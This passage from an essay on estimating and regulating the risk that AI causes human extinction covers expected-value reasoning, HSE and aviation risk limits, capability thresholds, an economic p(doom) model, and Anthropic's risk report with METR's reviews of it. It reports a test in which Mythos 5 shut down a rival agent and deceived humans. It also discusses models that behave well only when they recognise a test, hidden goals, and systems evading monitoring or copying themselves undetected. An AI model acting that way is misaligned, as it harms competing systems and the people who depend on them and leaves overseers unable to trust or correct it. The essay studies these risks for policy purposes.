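4. The harm then grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite. Taken literally, this means that people today should give up almost everything to protect the future.

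In a simpler example, a hazard is certain to kill at least one person and has a 1 in $x$ chance of killing more than $x$ people. Outcomes with between 1 and 10 deaths add about 2.3 to the expected number of deaths. Each further tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 deaths, adds another 2.3, so the expected number grows without limit unless the death toll is capped. If the chance of exceeding a given death toll instead fell a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, the ranges would add 1.8, 0.18, 0.018 and so on, for a total of 2.

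William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Changing either assumption can make the expected loss finite. The assumption about consumption also implies that a society would pay almost any price to remove an infinitesimal chance of losing everything, and no society behaves like that. In Nordhaus's own model of the climate and the economy, very high warming caused an economic catastrophe only if damages also rose steeply and governments failed to act.

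The theorem doesn't apply to a count of deaths among people now alive, because that count can't exceed the current population. In the simpler example, limiting deaths to 8.3 billion gives an expected total of about 24, and the chance that everyone dies contributes only one of those deaths. But if extinction also prevents $10^{16}$ future lives, the same chance contributes 1.2 million, far more than all the smaller disasters combined. A limit therefore makes the answer finite but not reliable. For future lives, the limit could be 30 billion or $10^{36}$, depending on the assumptions.

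Weitzman's point about uncertainty also applies here in a milder form. Suppose a rater thinks the sceptics' 0.1% is nine times as likely to be right as the concerned group's 25%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% plus 0.1 × 25%, or about 2.6%, which gives 215 million expected deaths. Nearly all of them come from the estimate that the rater thinks is probably wrong. Similarly, when an argument puts a risk very low, the small chance that the argument is flawed can outweigh the calculated risk.

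### Three different disagreements

People who reject a figure such as 8.3 million expected deaths may be disputing the likelihood, the value placed on the outcome, or the rule of multiplying the two. It helps to know which, because what could change their minds depends on the objection.

| In dispute | What the disagreement looks like | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | One rater says 0.1% and another says 25% | Evidence about AI systems and how people respond to them |
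| Value | One counts 8.3 billion lives and another counts $10^{16}$ | Demography in part, but mostly ethical argument |
| Rule | Both accept the same numbers but choose differently | Argument about how to choose under uncertainty |

Disagreement about the value of extinction can even change the sign of the product. Greaves notes that people who care much more about reducing suffering than about increasing happiness are less likely to think early extinction would be bad. For someone who thinks extinction would be good on balance, a higher likelihood raises the expected value.

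People can agree on how severe and how likely a risk is and still disagree about whether to multiply the two. Suppose one policy saves 5 million people for certain, and another removes a 0.1% chance that all 8.3 billion people die, which saves 8.3 million in expectation. Two ministers could accept all these numbers and agree to count only people now alive. One might still choose the second policy because it saves more people in expectation, while the other might choose the first because it will almost certainly save more people. Further research on AI risk wouldn't settle their disagreement if it confirmed the 0.1% estimate.

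Two people can also arrive at the same product while disagreeing about both severity and likelihood. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance and counts only the 8.3 billion people alive today gets 8.3 million expected deaths. Someone who counts $10^{16}$ future lives gets an expected loss of 8.3 million lives with a chance of less than one in a billion. If both revised their estimates to one in a million, the first person's expected loss would fall to 8,300 lives, while the second's would rise to 10 billion.

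## Deciding and reporting when the rating is uncertain

Governments often set a limit on the risk from reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and ask the operator to show that the risk is below it. This works when different assessors would reach roughly the same estimate. Assessors don't agree on the risk that AI will cause human extinction, but a minister still has to decide whether to act.

### Limits on tolerable risk

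The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out its approach to judging risk from nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other industries. HSE normally considers an activity unacceptable if it gives a member of the public a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

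Aviation regulators limit how likely each type of aircraft failure can be. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be no more likely than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they divided that rate by 100. A manufacturer can show that a design meets the limit with data on how often its valves, sensors and computers fail.

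HSE did not intend its limits to apply to human extinction, but applying them to the main estimates shows what an AI regulator would face. The table spreads each estimate evenly over the period it covers.

| Estimate | Average risk per year | HSE's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million by 2100 (public, answering in odds) | About 1 in 2 billion | Broadly acceptable |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters) | About 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable if reduced as far as reasonable |
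| 3% by 2100 (AI experts) | About 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
| Over 10% within a decade (Hubinger) | Over 1 in 100 | Unacceptable |

A regulator could reach any of HSE's three verdicts by choosing whom to believe, and a company allowed to choose its own assessor could get the verdict it wanted. An aircraft manufacturer would find this much harder because an inspector can test the valves.

A yearly limit might take effect too late to stop development. The AI experts also gave extinction a 0.02% chance by 2030, or about 1 in 40,000 a year, which is in HSE's middle band. On their figures, the limit would let development continue now and forbid it only later.

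HSE's limit for individuals is also the same whether people die separately or all at once. Under a stricter HSE guideline, an accident killing 50 or more people at one industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. Reducing that rate in proportion to the number of deaths would give a limit for extinction of about 1 in 830 billion a year. Nobody could show that AI met such a limit, or distinguish a risk of that size from one a thousand times larger.

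### From risk limits to tests of ability

A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. A capability threshold is an ability, such as copying itself to outside computers without detection, that would make an AI system too dangerous without further safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds better founded in principle but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, which could guide decisions more directly if risk estimates improve.

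Suppose a regulator allows each new model at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Analysts think a model able to copy itself undetected would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The company must then test for that ability. If the company finds it, it must either add safeguards that cut the risk a hundredfold or keep the model off the market.

The 1 in 1,000 estimate is as open to dispute as any other, and a sceptic who preferred 1 in 10 million would see no need for the safeguards. But the two sides can argue about this before a finished product and its revenue depend on the answer. Afterwards, they only have to agree on whether the model can copy itself.

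It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development, including AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed that threshold. METR remained uncertain even though it had extensive non-public data for the review.

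A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. If it can do so as its models approach a threshold, that threshold restrains it much less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the policy behind Anthropic's thresholds as a plan of action that the company can change at any time, and says outsiders therefore mainly have to trust it. Anthropic has since updated its threshold for automated AI research, according to its August risk report, though the change may have been sensible.

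### How much risk to accept for faster growth

A limit on risk does not account for what people might gain by accepting that risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, weigh the risk against the gain by imagining a benevolent planner who chooses on behalf of humanity. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if AI does not take over the main decisions. If AI takes over and shares human goals, consumption grows much faster, by 30% a year in their main example. If it takes over with other goals, everyone dies at once. Growiec and Prettner assume that such fast growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

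Write $W_0$ for the total value of the slow-growing future, $W_A$ for the value of the fast-growing one, and $p$ for the chance of extinction, which has a value of zero. The gamble is worth taking if $(1-p)W_A$ is greater than $W_0$, so the highest acceptable risk is

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{W_0}{W_A}.$$

To find the two totals, Growiec and Prettner add up the value of consumption over time and give later years less weight, at a rate of 3% a year. They value consumption $C$, measured in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive, as

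$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\theta} - 1}{1-\theta}.$$

Here $\theta$ is risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At $\theta = 1$ the formula becomes a logarithm, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. When $\theta$ is above 1, total value can never exceed $1/(\theta-1)$.

| Risk aversion ($\theta$) | Does value have a ceiling? | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
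|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | No | 45% |
| 1.5 (their baseline) | Yes | 0.28% |
| 2 | Yes | About 1 in 87,000 |

The baseline answer is 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the paper's table and summary show that this is a mistake.) The forecasting tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and its AI experts gave 6%. If either figure is roughly the risk in the model, the baseline planner should refuse to build such AI but a planner with $\theta = 1$ should build it, so the planner's attitude to risk matters more here than which group of forecasters is right.

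The result is so strict because the baseline planner has almost nothing left to gain. At $\theta = 1.5$, the value of consumption cannot exceed 2. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum, which already has a value of 1.99. Even unlimited wealth would raise that by less than half a percent, which does not justify a 1% chance of losing everything.

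That starting point deserves as much scrutiny as $\theta$. It implies that if people now consume $47,000 worth of goods a year, the minimum for staying alive would be $1 a year, which is far too low. Setting today's consumption at 100 times the minimum instead, with the rest of the baseline unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 6%.

The discount rate affects the answer too. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner accepts a higher immediate risk. This is true at $\theta = 1$, where lowering the rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the limit from 45% to 88%. In their baseline, however, the same change lowers the limit from 0.28% to 0.08%. They find that the baseline planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At 3% a year, everything after that date carries about 0.28% of the future's total weight. Someone who thinks later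 generations count as much as this one would not accept extinction on those terms.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the acceptable risk would be higher if AI also cured diseases or prevented other catastrophes. This could matter a lot, because people who would gain little from more money might still gain much from longer lives. They also expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision, rather than anyone like their planner. In their view, these leaders' careers suggest an unusual willingness to take risks, and they may feel forced to keep up with rivals.

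The model also implies that, even at $\theta = 1$, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity spends far too little on AI safety research. But the 87.5% figure measures what removing the risk would be worth, not how much risk the research would remove, and it would be the same if the research were useless. Their conclusion is probably right if the research works at all, since the world spends so little on it now, but showing that it works requires evidence about the research itself.

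### Measures that help at any estimate

Another approach is to look for policies that do not depend on the probability estimate, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they doubt that a government that restricted open releases of AI models could justify its decision to the people and companies who benefit from those releases.

A policy modelled on aviation rules would help whichever estimate of the risk is right. European rules forbid any aircraft design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. A government could similarly require two independent safeguards before an AI system takes any action that people can't reverse. This requirement would also protect against ordinary software faults and hackers, so it might be worth having even if the risk of extinction were zero.

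Some choices depend on how likely extinction is, and whether to halt AI development is the clearest case. Suppose a programme to detect disease outbreaks saves a million lives from ordinary epidemics, after allowing for its cost, and also removes a hundredth of the extinction risk from AI. Suppose a ten-year halt to AI development causes 50 million deaths by delaying new medicines but removes half of the extinction risk. These figures are invented and count only the 8.3 billion people now alive.

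| Risk of extinction without either policy | Disease detection | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Saves 1.0 million | Costs 49.6 million |
| 1% | Saves 1.8 million | Costs 8.5 million |
| 10% | Saves 9.3 million | Saves 365 million |

Disease detection is worthwhile in every row, so a government can adopt it without settling the argument about AI. But if the risk is 10%, a government that adopts only measures of this kind gives up the chance to save hundreds of millions of people in expectation.

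But the minister only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 1.2%, the point at which the halt breaks even on these figures. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are on opposite sides of it, which makes this a hard case. The break-even point also depends on other assumptions. If developers elsewhere carried on and the halt removed only a twentieth of the risk, it would rise to 12%.

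A government could also decide now what evidence would make it impose a halt later. That halt would be easier to justify to the people it hurt, because they could see the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence may arrive too late, which is the main weakness of waiting. The plan also works only if somebody can detect the danger when it comes.

### Anthropic's verdict and METR's doubts

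Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is one of the most detailed attempts by a company to do this. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system, Model 2. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. In February the rating was "very low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. ITmedia links the change to behaviour in tests, including an experiment in which several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

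One of the eight claims in Anthropic's case is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without the company knowing. Four supporting claims rest on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed harmful training, a review of how the company trained these models, and tests of the finished models. The strongest wording in any of these four is "unlikely", and in two it is only "somewhat unlikely".

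Several weak reassurances can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose severe misalignment starts out as likely as not, and each of the four reassurances cuts the odds to a third. The odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of just over 1%, if the four are independent, but only to 1 to 3, or 25%, if they all repeat the same information. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could make several of the four reassurances misleading at once.

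In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

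Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Any account of the review should include these details, because readers told only that "an outside group agreed" could assume there was a full audit.

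A verdict can stay the same while the confidence behind it varies widely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal, and testers find nothing using tests that never raise false alarms. If the tests catch such a goal 90% of the time, the chance falls to 1.1%. If they catch it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 7.2%.

Suppose that even a model with such a goal would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, because it is not capable enough. The risk is then 0.001% with the good tests and 0.007% with the poor ones, and a company could reasonably call both low. If a later model with such a goal would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same test results imply a risk of 0.5% or 3.6%. The poor tests were just as weak for the earlier model, but this hardly mattered while the model was too limited to do much harm.

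METR's earlier reviews follow the same pattern. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of their limited capabilities. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found several of the supporting claims weak and relied partly on weeks of use without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. These verdicts are reassuring about the models reviewed but much less so about the next ones, because limited capability will stop being a reason to rate the risk low as models improve.

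Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the October review in one heading, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A headline that reported only the low risk would be accurate, but it would omit the doubts about methodology, which are the most useful part for predicting what comes next. The post also describes a dispute about what should follow from such doubts. Nathan Calvin, a critic, objects that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, the company can carry on as before even if an outside reviewer finds the evidence far from adequate.

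"Low" in Anthropic's report refers only to catastrophic harm from particular models in mid-2026, so it doesn't conflict with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction over the next decade. Quoting it as an estimate of extinction risk, or of the risk this century, would misrepresent it.

### A worked risk statement

The statement below takes its range from the 2022 tournament because its question came closest to human extinction through loss of control. It also includes what nobody knows, in the spirit of Lohn's advice to report evidence and ignorance separately.

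| Part | Statement, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Every living human dies because of AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. |
| Period | From now until the end of 2100. The estimate includes the chance that nobody builds such systems and the effect of whatever precautions people take. |
| Range | 0.4% to 3%. These are the medians for superforecasters and AI experts. The middle 90% of individual estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%. |
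| Basis | Judgement, without a record of past cases or a tested model. The forecasters' question also counted misuse and any fall in population below 5,000, which makes the range too high for this outcome. They also underestimated AI progress, which may make it too low. |
| Ignorance | Nobody knows whether much more capable systems will pursue goals that conflict with human survival, whether today's tests would reveal it, or whether any method could kill the last survivors. |
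| What would raise it | The arrival of AI that can cheaply replace human labour. The same forecasters gave 1% and 6% on the assumption that this happens by 2070. AI systems that evade monitoring in ordinary use, or run power stations and data centres for months without people, would also raise it. |
| What would lower it | Tests that reliably find hidden goals which researchers have planted in models, with outside evaluators confirming the results on the most capable systems. |

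The statement gives neither a midpoint nor a colour rating such as Turchin and Denkenberger's orange, because either would hide an eightfold disagreement. A minister with time for only one sentence could say that forecasters' typical estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100 run from 0.4% to 3%, that these are judgements, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to narrow the range.
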